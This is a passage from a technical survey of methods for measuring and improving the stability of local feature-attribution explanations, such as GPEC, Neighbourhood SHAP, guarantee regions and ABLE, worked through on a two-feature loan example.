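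2. Give each boundary point a weight $w_i(x)$ proportional to $\exp(-\rho\|x-m_i\|^2)$, scaled so that the weights for each input add up to 1.
3. Compute the similarity of two inputs as the weighted average

$$k(x,x') = \sum_i \sum_j w_i(x)\,w_j(x')\,\exp\bigl(-\lambda\, d_{geo}(m_i,m_j)\bigr).$$

In the loan model, the boundary point closest to applicant A is (0, 0.3) and the one closest to B is (0.3, 0). The path between them along the boundary runs through the corner and is 0.6 long. If $\rho$ is so large that only the closest boundary point counts, and $\lambda = 1$, the similarity between A and B is 0.55. A third applicant at (0.2, 0.441) is as far from A as B is, but on A's side of the fold, and its similarity to A is 0.87. The measure therefore gives a lower similarity across the fold, but only with a suitable $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.1$, the value Hill and colleagues use for tabular data,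 the weights of both A and B spread over almost the same long stretch of the boundary, so A is about as similar to B as to itself.

A Gaussian process then turns the similarities into an uncertainty. This is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from known values, on the assumption that similar inputs have similar values, and gives a variance for each prediction. For feature $d$ at a new input $x^*$, the variance is

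$$V_d(x^*) = k(x^*,x^*) - k_*^{\top}\,(K+\Sigma_d)^{-1}\,k_*.$$

$K$ contains the similarities among the inputs that already have explanations, $k_*$ contains their similarities to $x^*$, and $\Sigma_d$ represents the approximation noise. The subtracted term is the amount by which the known explanations reduce the uncertainty. It is small when few of them are for inputs similar to $x^*$ or when they are noisy.

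This formula does not include the attributions. With exact attributions and the same settings, GPEC therefore gives the gradient and the Shapley values of A the same uncertainty, even though the gradient changes ten times as much between A and B as the Shapley values do. The estimate can warn that attributions may be unstable at a point in the input space, but it cannot show which attribution method is more stable there.

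Hill and colleagues also prove that bending a flat piece of the boundary lowers the similarity between inputs. They state this for every pair of inputs, but their proof covers only sufficiently small values of $\rho$. The result also applies to $k(x^*,x^*)$, the uncertainty before any explanation is known, so it doesn't show whether the final variance rises.

### Distance and complexity

If the decision boundary is flat, two inputs directly above the same boundary point get the same GPEC uncertainty from the boundary, even if one is at the threshold and the other is far away. The squared distance from an input to any boundary point is the input's squared height above the boundary plus a squared distance along it. The height multiplies every weight by the same factor, and scaling the weights to add up to 1 removes that factor.

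Near a bend, distance from the boundary matters because it affects which parts of the boundary get the most weight. But greater distance does not always increase similarity. Applicants at (5.2, 5.3) and (5.3, 5.2) are far from refusal, and their closest boundary points are 10.6 apart along the boundary. With a large $\rho$, their similarity is practically zero, much lower than that of A and B. This low similarity is a reasonable warning for gradients, which also reverse there.

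The clearest experiment used a synthetic classifier with two features and the boundary $x_2 = 2\cos(10/x_1)$, which oscillates faster as $x_1$ approaches 0. Hill and colleagues sorted inputs into bins by $x_1$. GPEC's average uncertainty was highest in the four bins between −4 and 4, where the boundary is most complex, while three competing methods showed no such pattern. The result shows an effect of complexity but doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because each bin covered the whole range of $x_2$ and so mixed inputs close to the boundary with distant ones.

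In another experiment, they simplified the classifiers by penalising the number of leaves in tree models and large weights in neural networks. BayesLIME, a version of LIME that reports its own sampling uncertainty, served as one comparison:

| Data set | GPEC, no penalty | GPEC, strongest penalty | BayesLIME, no penalty | BayesLIME, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (income) | 1.573 | 1.158 | 0.097 | 0.095 |
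| Online shoppers | 0.209 | 0.092 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| German credit | 2.665 | 0.250 | 0.085 | 0.045 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.236 | 0.078 | 2.452 | 0.737 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.378 | 0.063 | 2.605 | 0.666 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 0.029 | 0.028 | – | – |

With simpler models, GPEC's uncertainty fell on every data set, though hardly at all on CIFAR10. BayesLIME's uncertainty also fell, by about half for German credit and by more for the digits and clothing images, so simpler models reduced sampling noise too.

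These experiments compare GPEC's uncertainty estimate with the complexity of the boundary or the model, which GPEC is designed to measure. None of them tests whether attributions differ more between neighbouring inputs where GPEC reports high uncertainty. They are therefore good evidence that the estimate responds to complexity, but much weaker evidence that it predicts unstable rankings.

A case study shows how one might use the estimate with a model that predicted type 2 diabetes from 27 features of 3,329 patients. For the five patients with sodium levels below the normal range, BayesLIME gave sodium almost no importance, but GPEC rated these attributions as moderately uncertain. Two overnight hospital stays in a year generally had a large attribution while three or four had little, and uncertainty was also elevated for these numbers of stays. Hill and colleagues suspect that the model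 overfitted because few patients had two to four stays. If so, smoothing the explanation would hide a fault in the model.

Most of the computing time goes to locating the boundary. Training took 22 to 36 minutes for the tabular data sets and over four hours for CIFAR10. After that, 100 estimates on tabular data took less than 0.4 seconds, compared with 5 to 140 seconds for a SHAP method with built-in uncertainty.

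### What makes an instance stable

Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, found that some inputs have explanations with almost no uncertainty, and called these inputs stable instances. They measured only resampling variance, using Kendall's coefficient of concordance, $W$, to compare the feature rankings from repeated runs. $W$ is 1 when all runs agree, and the uncertainty is $1-W$.

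They computed this for LIME on 1,000 inputs each from a diabetes data set with 8 features and a synthetic one with 100. In both data sets, the distribution of uncertainty had two peaks, one near zero and one clearly positive, so they called an input stable if its uncertainty was below 0.02 in the diabetes data or 0.2 in the synthetic data. By these thresholds, 69% of the diabetes inputs and 28% of the synthetic ones were stable.

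Madaan and colleagues attribute the difference to which nearby part of the boundary each run samples. If two parts are about equally far from an input but have different orientations, some runs will mostly sample one and some the other. They predicted that an input would be stable if its second-closest boundary point was at least 5% farther away than its closest. The rule works well, with a reported average precision of 89.2% and recall of 95.1% over both data sets and both LIME and Kernel SHAP, although the shares in their table average to about 92% and 91%.

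In the loan model, an approved applicant is at distances $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the two sides of the boundary. For A, one distance is 50% larger than the other, so the rule predicts a stable explanation. It makes the same prediction for an applicant at (0.02, 0.03), who is ten times closer to refusal. For the applicant at (5.2, 5.3), the distances differ by only 2%, so the rule predicts an unstable explanation. As with GPEC, absolute distance does not determine the result. The rule also classifies both A and B as stable, although their gradients rank the features in opposite orders, because it predicts whether reruns will agree, not whether neighbours will.

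One result favours the idea that explanations are least reliable at the boundary itself. For 94% of inputs, LIME's uncertainty was higher at the closest boundary point than at the input. This compares only two positions per input, so it doesn't establish that uncertainty declines steadily with distance from the boundary.

More complex models also had less stable explanations. Madaan and colleagues counted the boundary points within 5% of the closest distance. The average count was 3.7 for logistic regression and 29.8 for a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and across five models on the diabetes data, the average count had a correlation of 0.84 with uncertainty. But a continuous boundary always has more points right beside the closest one, so the count depends on how the search picks its points. This may be why logistic regression averages well above 1 even though its boundary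 is flat.

### A defect or a faithful change

One view is that instability is a defect of the explainer, because two nearly identical inputs with the same prediction should have nearly identical explanations. The local Lipschitz estimate rests on this view, and LINEX is meant to fix the defect by finding one stable explanation for a whole neighbourhood.

The opposing view is that a faithful explanation has to change where the model's behaviour changes. Ghorbani and colleagues interpreted their fragile gradients this way. The example of the two patients fits this view well, because their explanations could agree only if the model were different.

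Rerunning the explainer on the same input distinguishes the two cases. If the ranking changes, the model cannot be the cause. The experiments on stable instances show that this happens often, and Hill and colleagues found that cutting the number of samples from 200 to 5 raised the uncertainty for most test points and lowered it for none. So for sampling methods, the defect view is right about part of the instability. It is wrong about the rest, because the gradients of A and B are exact and still reverse, and Shapley values became more stable when Lin and colleagues trained smoother networks without changing the explanation method.

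The faithful-change view has a weakness too, since an attribution can describe the model correctly and still be a poor guide to its decisions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 data sets and found that models with identical predictions can have substantially different attributions, especially when they belong to different model classes. A bank could replace its model with another that makes the same decisions and end up giving applicants different reasons. The study compared different models rather than neighbouring inputs, but it shows that a correct explanation of a model's function need not be the only explanation of the decision.

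Neither stability nor faithfulness is enough by itself. An explanation that only repeated the model's prediction would be perfectly faithful, but an applicant would learn no more from it than from a list that is the same for everyone.

### When a local explanation is informative

The example of the repeated prediction comes from *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a mathematical test for whether an explanation adds knowledge. Suppose the recipient knows only that the model's score function $f$ belongs to some class $\mathcal F$. The prediction $f(x_0)$ rules out every function with a different value at $x_0$, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the functions that remain form a strictly less complex set than the prediction alone leaves.

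They measure complexity by how well a set of functions $\mathcal G$ can fit random labels. Draw $n$ random inputs $x_i$, give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and take the function in the set that matches the labels best. The average result is the Rademacher complexity,

$$R_n(\mathcal G) = E\Bigl[\sup_{g \in \mathcal G} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\Bigr].$$

If the recipient knows that the model is linear, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the gradient and one value determine a linear function. Only one function remains, so the complexity falls to zero.

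If the recipient knows only that the function is differentiable and takes values between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative at all. We can change the function that best fits the random labels so that its gradient at $x_0$ matches the reported one, and confine the change to a ball around $x_0$ too small to contain any of the $n$ random inputs. The changed function fits the labels just as well, so the gradient has not reduced the complexity. The same argument works for functions that stay within a narrow band around a straight line but may wiggle inside it. Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't help unless we also limit how fast it changes.

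Shapley values use the model's behaviour over a much larger area, but they have the same problem. They are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep tree's outputs at those points can change without affecting how it fits the random inputs. If the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth, Shapley values become informative, given enough random inputs.

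Another remedy is to add information to the explanation. A locally stable gradient explanation reports the gradient together with a radius $r$ and a constant $\delta$ such that

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\| \le \delta\,\|x-y\|$$

for all $x$ and $y$ within $r$ of $x_0$. Günther and colleagues prove that this explanation is informative for differentiable functions with bounded gradients, for which the gradient alone is not. The reason is that inside the ball, the linear prediction from the gradient can be wrong by at most $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\|x-x_0\|^2$.

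For applicant A, the fold is 0.071 away and the gradient is constant up to there, so the bank could report (1, 0) with $r = 0.07$ and $\delta = 0$. A would learn that raising the income margin by 0.05 adds 0.05 to the score and that changing the debt margin by 0.05 has no effect. A would also learn not to assume this holds for a fall of 0.3 in the debt margin. The bank must be able to prove its claim, so it cannot use a local Lipschitz estimate found by search as $\delta$, because such an estimate is only a lower bound.

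One objection is that a local explanation only needs to justify one decision, not reveal the function the model computes. Günther and colleagues reply that all the practical methods probe the model at other inputs, so their results must reflect its behaviour there. They conclude that current local methods are hard to accept for auditing, regulation and high-risk uses, including under the EU's AI Act, unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable.

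The mathematics is convincing, but the practical conclusion depends on what the recipient can assume. The class of all differentiable functions includes many that no bank would obtain by training a model on loan data. The test also determines only whether an explanation is informative, and Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work. Gradients count as informative for any finite limit on how fast they change, even one so large that the explanation would be useless in practice.

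### Guarantee regions

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, had already proposed a way to report where an explanation holds. Their explanation is a surrogate $g$ for the model $f$, and it counts as faithful at $x$ if $|f(x)-g(x)|$ is below a chosen tolerance. The guarantee region is a box around the explained input, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, so anyone can check whether another input lies inside. The box's purity is the share of its volume where the surrogate is faithful. They require a purity of at least 99%, with 99% confidence.

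They want the largest such box, but prove that even approximating it can require a number of model evaluations on the order of $\binom{D}{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor}$ for $D$ features. That is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. Their algorithm therefore builds up a large box, not necessarily the largest, from smaller ones:

1. For each feature, hold all others fixed and find an interval in which the surrogate stays faithful.
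2. Merge the results for groups of features, adding one feature at a time and searching only within the limits already found.
3. At each step, draw random points until 100 of them are faithful, then look for a box that contains as many faithful points as possible and no unfaithful ones.
4. Test the box on new random points. If the surrogate is unfaithful at any of them, add those points to the unfaithful ones and search again.

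A single test needs 459 points to ensure that a box with less than 99% purity passes less than 1% of the time. The algorithm uses more points per test to allow for repeated testing. The merging works best if the ideal box for several features always fits inside the ideal box for fewer of them, which is not true of every model.

Havasi and colleagues explained random forests on five data sets. They compared their search with a ball around the input and with a greedy method that expands a small box step by step. The table gives the average volume of the region for a linear surrogate as a power of ten, so a value higher by 1 means a region ten times as large.

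| Data set | Features | Ball | Greedy box | Box search | Evaluations, greedy box | Evaluations, box search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 187,000 | 16,000 |
| Diabetes | 10 | −2.7 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 498,000 | 52,000 |
| Boston housing | 13 | −5.7 | −0.4 | 5.5 | 678,000 | 75,000 |
| Wine | 13 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 688,000 | 70,000 |
| Cancer | 30 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 20.9 | 1,700,000 | 245,000 |

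The box search found the largest region every time, with far fewer evaluations than the greedy method. A large box may be mostly empty, so volume alone could be misleading. On synthetic data with ten features, the box from the box search also contained 53% of the cluster of points around the explained input, compared with 14% for the greedy box and 0.5% for the ball.

Havasi and colleagues also tested whether the box exposes a misleading explanation. They used a surrogate that gave an important feature zero weight, and computed its box once for a model that ignored the feature and once for a model that used it. They kept only inputs for which the forest's confidence was at most 80%, to exclude those far from the decision boundary. On all five data sets, the box was much shorter along that feature when the model used it. This difference is partly due to how they selected the inputs, because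 they had also removed those at which the misleading surrogate stayed faithful over more than 30% of the feature's range.

The guarantee's meaning depends on how faithfulness is defined. In the comparison of volumes, the surrogate counted as faithful wherever it predicted the same class as the forest, even if the probabilities differed widely. For applicant A, the surrogate $g = x_1$ gives all the weight to income. It predicts the model's class for every applicant with a positive debt margin, so a box with full purity can include B, for whom the gradient gives all the weight to debt. If faithfulness instead requires a score within 0.05 of the model's, no box with full purity can include B, because the surrogate's score there is off by 0.1. Only under this stricter definition can B tell from the box that A's explanation doesn't apply.

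The 99% threshold also matters for the theory. Günther and colleagues show that a box in which every point has the same predicted class is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. A box with any known lower purity is not, because a deep tree can fit all the random labels inside the part of the box where the class may differ. A similar argument seems to apply to a surrogate that is faithful in 99% of a box. This reflects the strictness of the test more than the value of the box, since a bank officer would surely prefer a 99% guarantee to none.

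*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) likewise replaces an all-or-nothing guarantee with a proportion, the share of perturbations up to a given size that leave the prediction unchanged. For a LIME explanation of an image classifier, the guarantee that no perturbation changes the prediction held only up to size 2, but the share can be reported for larger perturbations.

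## Changing which samples count as neighbours

A guarantee region shows where an explanation holds but doesn't change the explanation. Neighbourhood SHAP and ABLE (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation) also return one explanation per input, but they change the samples used to compute it. Neighbourhood SHAP compares the input mainly with similar data, while ABLE places samples on both sides of the nearest part of the decision boundary.

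### Comparing an input with similar data

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues motivate Neighbourhood SHAP with a function that jumps where $x_1$ crosses 0:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases} 2x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1 > 0,\\ -x_2^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At $x_2 = 2$, the output is 8 for every positive $x_1$ and −4 for every other $x_1$. At $x_1 = 0.1$, a small decrease in $x_1$ can lower the output by 12, while at $x_1 = 2$ no small change in $x_1$ affects the output. One would expect a local method to give $x_1$ a larger attribution at 0.1 than at 2.

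Ordinary Shapley values give it the same credit in both. Suppose the two features are independent and standard normal, so that $x_2^2$ averages 1 and $x_1$ is positive half the time. For any positive $x_1$, the average outputs with different sets of features fixed are

$$v(\emptyset) = \tfrac12(2) + \tfrac12(-1) = 0.5,\quad v(\{1\}) = 2,\quad v(\{2\}) = \tfrac12(8)+\tfrac12(-4) = 2,\quad v(\{1,2\}) = 8.$$

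The Shapley value of $x_1$ averages its effect over the two orders:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(2-0.5)+(8-2)\bigr] = 3.75.$$

For any other $x_1$, $v(\{1\})$ is −1 and $v(\{1,2\})$ is −4, so $\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(-1-0.5)+(-4-2)] = -3.75$. The calculation depends only on the sign of $x_1$. In the experiments, LIME's attribution for $x_1$ was also flat on each side of the boundary.

Neighbourhood SHAP keeps the Shapley formula and changes the averages. When the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$, it fills in the others from reference points $x^*_1,\dots,x^*_L$ and weights each point by its closeness to $x$:

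$$v(S) \approx \frac{\sum_i d_i\, f(x_S, x^*_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad d_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_{\bar S}-x^*_{i,\bar S}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

$\bar S$ is the set of features to fill in, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ plays the same role as LIME's kernel width. This estimator is a ratio of two random sums, so it generally has some bias, which disappears as the number of reference points grows, although Ghalebikesabi and colleagues call it unbiased.

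For the step function, we can compute the result exactly. Let $p$ be the weighted share of reference data with positive $x_1$, and $q$ the weighted average of $x_2^2$. The attribution of $x_1$ is then $1.5\,(1-p)(4+q)$ on the positive side and $-1.5\,p\,(4+q)$ on the negative side. Without weighting, $p = 0.5$ and $q = 1$, which gives 3.75 and −3.75 again. With weighting, $p$ approaches 1 as $x_1$ moves away from the boundary on the positive side, and the attribution falls towards zero.

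| $x_1$ | Ordinary SHAP | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 3.75 | 4.58 | 5.45 | 5.97 |
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 4.16 | 4.31 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 2.58 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 1.14 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The weighted attributions now show how close the input is to the boundary, but they are less stable. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the attribution falls by 3.3 between $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_1 = 0.5$, where ordinary SHAP does not change. The jump at the boundary also grows, from 7.5 to 10.9. The guarantee that Lin and colleagues proved for Shapley values would not cover this method even for a smooth model, because it assumes that the reference data stay fixed when the input moves.

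Weighting does not remove the reversal in the loan example either. If both margins are independent and standard normal in the population, ordinary Shapley values are (0.36, 0.40) for applicant A and (0.40, 0.36) for B. Weighting with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes them to (0.005, 0.004) and (0.004, 0.005). The two applicants still get opposite rankings, and each ranking has flipped. A stands out more for the debt margin when compared with everyone, but A's score depends more on income when the comparison is with similar applicants.

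### Choosing the bandwidth, and the reported experiments

With a very large bandwidth, Neighbourhood SHAP gives the ordinary Shapley values. As the bandwidth shrinks to zero, every attribution goes to zero, because the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the weighted average of nearby predictions. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore rescale the attributions before comparing them across bandwidths.

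A small bandwidth also leaves few reference points with any weight. For the step function at (0.5, 2), 1,000 reference points with $\sigma = 0.5$ are equivalent to about 35 equally weighted ones when both features need filling in. With $\sigma = 0.1$, they are equivalent to about one. In the supplement, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues show that attributions from small bandwidths become unstable where data are sparse. They suggest adapting the bandwidth, for example so that the closest 25% of the data never get more than 75% of the weight. They also suggest plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths, which needs no further model evaluations because a new bandwidth only changes the weights.

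Such plots showed sign changes on real data. One example from a bike-rental data set was a prediction for an observation with a temperature of 0.82, on a scale where the median was 0.50. Temperature had a positive attribution in ordinary SHAP and a negative one at small bandwidths. The correlation between temperature and rentals was +0.47 overall and −0.08 among observations within 0.05 of that temperature. Another example, from the Boston housing data, was a district where the share of lower-status residents was 18.76%. This share had a negative attribution in ordinary SHAP and a positive local one. Its correlation with house value was −0.76 overall and +0.15 among similar districts. These correlations make the sign changes plausible, although −0.08 is weak and the correlations describe the data rather than the model.

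Another experiment used a deceptive classifier trained on the COMPAS reoffending data. It predicted from race when an input looked real, and from an irrelevant column when the input looked like the artificial combinations of features that explanation methods generate. For ten randomly chosen people, Neighbourhood SHAP with $\sigma = 0.5$ gave the irrelevant column no weight, and gave race a larger share than Kernel SHAP did. Neighbourhood SHAP fills in features from similar people, which produces more realistic combinations, so the classifier was less likely to switch to the irrelevant column.

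On four data sets, smaller bandwidths also gave better predictions of a boosted-tree model's output near the input, as expected from a method that gives nearby data more weight. None of these tests measures whether neighbouring inputs get similar attributions. The supplement reports local Lipschitz estimates, but these compare ordinary SHAP with a companion method that averages the Shapley values of neighbouring inputs.

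*Local Spatial TreeSHAP* (2026), a study of flood resilience, weights the reference data by geographical distance. It uses the same weights as the random forest it explains, so each place is compared with the places its local model was trained on.

### How large a neighbourhood should be

Anyone using a surrogate method must also choose the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose the bank discloses only its decisions, and someone fits a linear surrogate to the decisions within a given radius of applicant A. Below a radius of 0.2, every sample is an approval and all coefficients are zero. Between 0.2 and 0.3, the samples cross only the income edge of the boundary, and income correctly gets all the weight. Beyond 0.3, they also cross the debt edge, and the surrogate gives weight to both income and debt.

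The useful range of radii runs from an applicant's smaller margin to the larger one. It is 0.249 to 0.251 for the applicant at (0.249, 0.251) and 5.2 to 5.3 for the applicant at (5.2, 5.3), so no single radius works for all three applicants. The 5% rule that Madaan and colleagues use to predict stable explanations in effect tests whether this range is wide enough.

If the bank discloses its scores, a small neighbourhood can work even if it contains no boundary, because the surrogate can follow the slope of the score. But LIME has trouble with small kernel widths. *s-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports coefficients of exactly zero at a width of 0.1 for a random forest trained on wine data. Changing the width from 0.75 to 100 rearranged the feature ranking. The zeros arise because the width changes only the weights of LIME's samples, and a small width puts almost all the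 weight on the explained input itself. *GLIME* (2023) traces LIME's instability between runs to the same tiny weights, which make the coefficients converge slowly.

Gaudel and colleagues instead draw the samples from a distribution that narrows with the width, so the coefficients approach the gradient as the width goes to zero. This helps with smooth models, but a random forest's output is constant between its thresholds, so the coefficients are still zero in a small enough neighbourhood. Gaudel and colleagues advise a larger width for such models.

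Averaging over a wider region can also give an attribution the wrong sign. In the step-function example, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fitted a linear surrogate to samples weighted by closeness. For $x_1$ between −0.4 and 0, the surrogate gave $x_2$ a positive coefficient, although raising $x_2$ lowers the output there. At $x_2 = 2$, the slope in $x_2$ is −4 on that side of the boundary and 8 on the other, so the average slope turns positive once more than about a third of the total sample weight lies across the boundary.

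*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) measures how the surrogate's error grows with the size of the neighbourhood. It compares LIME with two other methods, LEMON and HF-LIME. LEMON draws samples directly from the weighted neighbourhood but, like LIME, fits a linear surrogate. HF-LIME, the paper's own method, fits a piecewise linear one. The table shows the typical error in the predicted probability (root mean squared error) for a neural network on wine data with 13 features.

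| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

At the smallest width, better sampling removes most of LIME's error, and a more flexible surrogate does not reduce it further. At a width of 0.5, LEMON's error is almost three times that of HF-LIME, so forcing the surrogate to be linear causes much of the remaining error. Across their experiments, Shrestha and colleagues report that HF-LIME's error is 32% lower than LEMON's on average. However, HF-LIME computes a feature's attribution by combining the coefficients of all the surrogate's pieces that involve that feature, including pieces that do not apply at the explained input. Although the surrogate can bend at a fold, the attributions do not show which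 side of the fold the input is on.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) recommends large kernel widths to avoid the range where all coefficients vanish. But a large width gives every sample almost the same weight, so the explanation is hardly local. *Regional Explanations* (2026) finds that a slight change of width can alter LIME's coefficients considerably on German credit data, and points out that users can't tune the width to match the true local importance because they don't know it.

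### Finding the boundary before sampling

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that the centre of the neighbourhood matters as well as its size. A surrogate meant to describe the boundary relevant to a prediction should be fitted to samples surrounding that boundary. Samples centred on the input may include few or no examples of the other class, while sampling across the whole data set can let features that matter everywhere hide one that matters only locally.

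One example uses a random forest trained on two interlocking half-moons. LIME produced lines with similar slopes for three inputs, although the decision boundary ran in a different direction near each one. For another input, a smaller kernel width made the line more local, but it still did not match the nearby boundary.

Laugel and colleagues' alternative, Local Surrogate, generates points in a growing sphere around the input until one gets a different class. It then samples uniformly in a ball around that point and fits the surrogate there. To compare methods, they measured how well each surrogate separated the forest's two classes in a small ball around the original input, using AUC, where 1 is perfect. On four UCI data sets, default LIME scored between 0.64 and 0.86, and Local Surrogate between 0.79 and 0.98. Choosing the best kernel width for each data set raised LIME's score by at most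 0.03 and lowered it on one. On the half-moons, tuning brought LIME to 0.96, close to Local Surrogate's 0.97.

This is good evidence for moving the samples, but the measure makes sense only where the evaluation ball reaches the boundary. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a radius too small to cover the boundary would be inadequate.

A surrogate of the boundary also explains the decision rather than the score. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos et al., 2020) argues for this with the example of someone refused a mortgage. This person may not care that a better credit score would lower the estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would want to know what could change the decision. The method draws lines from the input to nearby training points of the other class and repeatedly halves each line to find where the class changes. It then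 samples around the closest crossing and fits a logistic regression.

For one patient in a heart-disease data set, the method of Vlassopoulos and colleagues gave the number of major vessels a large positive coefficient, while LIME gave it a large negative one. They attribute the contradiction to the methods' different goals, since theirs describes the nearest boundary and LIME describes the probabilities around the patient. A doctor who receives either list of coefficients needs to know which of the two it describes.

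### Pairs of points on both sides

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) finds the decision boundary with adversarial attacks, which search for a very small change to an input that changes its predicted class.

1. Generate 150 points around the input by adding random noise with a length of at most $r$. Khadka and colleagues use $r = 0.2$ on standardised features. Since they shorten any longer noise to exactly $r$, almost all the points lie at that distance.
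2. Attack each point to get a point $A$ just across the boundary.
3. Attack $A$ in turn to get a point $A'$ back on the original side. The two points bracket the boundary.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the classes of all 300 bracketing points, and read its coefficients as the attribution.

The logistic regression is fitted to classes, not probabilities, so the overall size of its coefficients depends on how close together the pairs are and on any penalty in the fit. That size does not show how steeply the classifier's probability changes, and only the relative sizes of the coefficients are informative.

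Khadka and colleagues tested four attacks. FGSM takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, PGD takes several such steps, and a variant of DeepFool estimates the shortest path to the boundary. HopSkipJump uses only the classifier's predictions, not its gradients. The experiments covered six UCI data sets (credit default, adult income, breast cancer, mushroom, car evaluation and forest cover type) and three kinds of neural network, for 18 classifiers in total. They explained 100 test inputs per data set and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

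The baselines were LIME, GLIME, USLIME (which favours samples the classifier is uncertain about) and CALIME (which generates samples that respect estimated causal relations). Khadka and colleagues measured stability by adding slight noise to an input and comparing the top five features before and after with the Jaccard index (the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set). They measured fidelity with $R^2$, which is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the classifier's probabilities exactly.

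| Method | Fidelity ($R^2$) | Stability (Jaccard) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE with PGD | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.4–3.8 |
| ABLE with DeepFool variant | 0.898 | 0.928 | 0.4–1.4 |
| ABLE with FGSM | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.1–0.5 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.1–4.1 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.1–0.2 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.2 |
| USLIME | 0.516 | 0.880 | 0.1–0.4 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 | 52–65 |

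The gain in stability is small and uneven. Some version of ABLE was the most stable method for eight of the 18 classifiers and tied for first on four, while a baseline won on the other six. GLIME was more stable than ABLE with FGSM on 11 classifiers, less stable on six and equal on one. The average favours FGSM because of a single network for forest cover type, where it scored 1.000 and GLIME 0.273. Without that network, both average 0.94. (The published average for FGSM, 0.932, is slightly below the 0.943 that its 18 individual results give.)

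The Jaccard index is also lenient, because it ignores changes of order among the top five features. The car data have only six features, so any two sets of five share at least four, and the score cannot fall below 0.67.

The reported difference in fidelity is much larger, but Khadka and colleagues evaluated ABLE on points within its small radius and each baseline on points from its own sampling procedure, which for LIME spread over a much wider area. A linear surrogate can fit a small area more easily, so the figures do not show how the methods would compare on the same points. An $R^2$ of about 0.9 is also surprisingly high for a surrogate trained only on class labels at the boundary, since it has to match probabilities around the input, which may be some distance from the boundary.

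### One line for two edges

Searching for the boundary avoids a neighbourhood that contains only one class, but it does not help where the boundary turns a corner. Vlassopoulos and colleagues tested their method on artificial flower data in which an input belongs to class A only if it meets two linear conditions, much as the bank requires two positive margins. In the simplest version, with five numerical features, the coefficients almost perfectly matched the direction of one of the two edges, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, compared with 0.773 for LIME (identical directions score 1). The similarity to the closer edge was only 0.906, because crossing that edge does not always change the class. In the loan example, an applicant with margins of (−0.1, −0.3) is closer to the income threshold, but would still be refused after crossing it.

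That method samples around a single boundary point. ABLE starts from many points, and near a corner, attacks from them can reach different edges. For applicant A with $r = 0.2$, about 62% of the starting points are closer to the income edge. If every attack follows the shortest path to the boundary and leaves a very narrow pair, the pairs from these points line up along $x_1 = 0$, and the pairs from the other 38% line up along $x_2 = 0$.

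No straight line separates all these pairs. A vertical line would separate those on the income edge, and a horizontal line would separate those on the debt edge. The logistic regression fits a slanted line that cuts across the corner, from about (0, 0.39) to (0.29, 0). This surrogate predicts refusal for an applicant at (0.05, 0.1), whom the bank approves, and approval for one at (−0.05, 0.5), whom the bank refuses.

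Scaled to add up to 1, the coefficients are about (0.58, 0.42) for A and (0.42, 0.58) for B. The feature rankings are still opposite, and neither pair of coefficients matches an actual edge of the boundary. With a radius below 0.07, all of A's pairs would lie on the income edge and all of B's on the debt edge. Each explanation would then be accurate, but the two would differ as much as the gradients do. With a radius much larger than the margins, both applicants would get nearly equal coefficients for income and debt, as if the boundary were a single diagonal.

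## Giving one stable explanation for the whole neighbourhood

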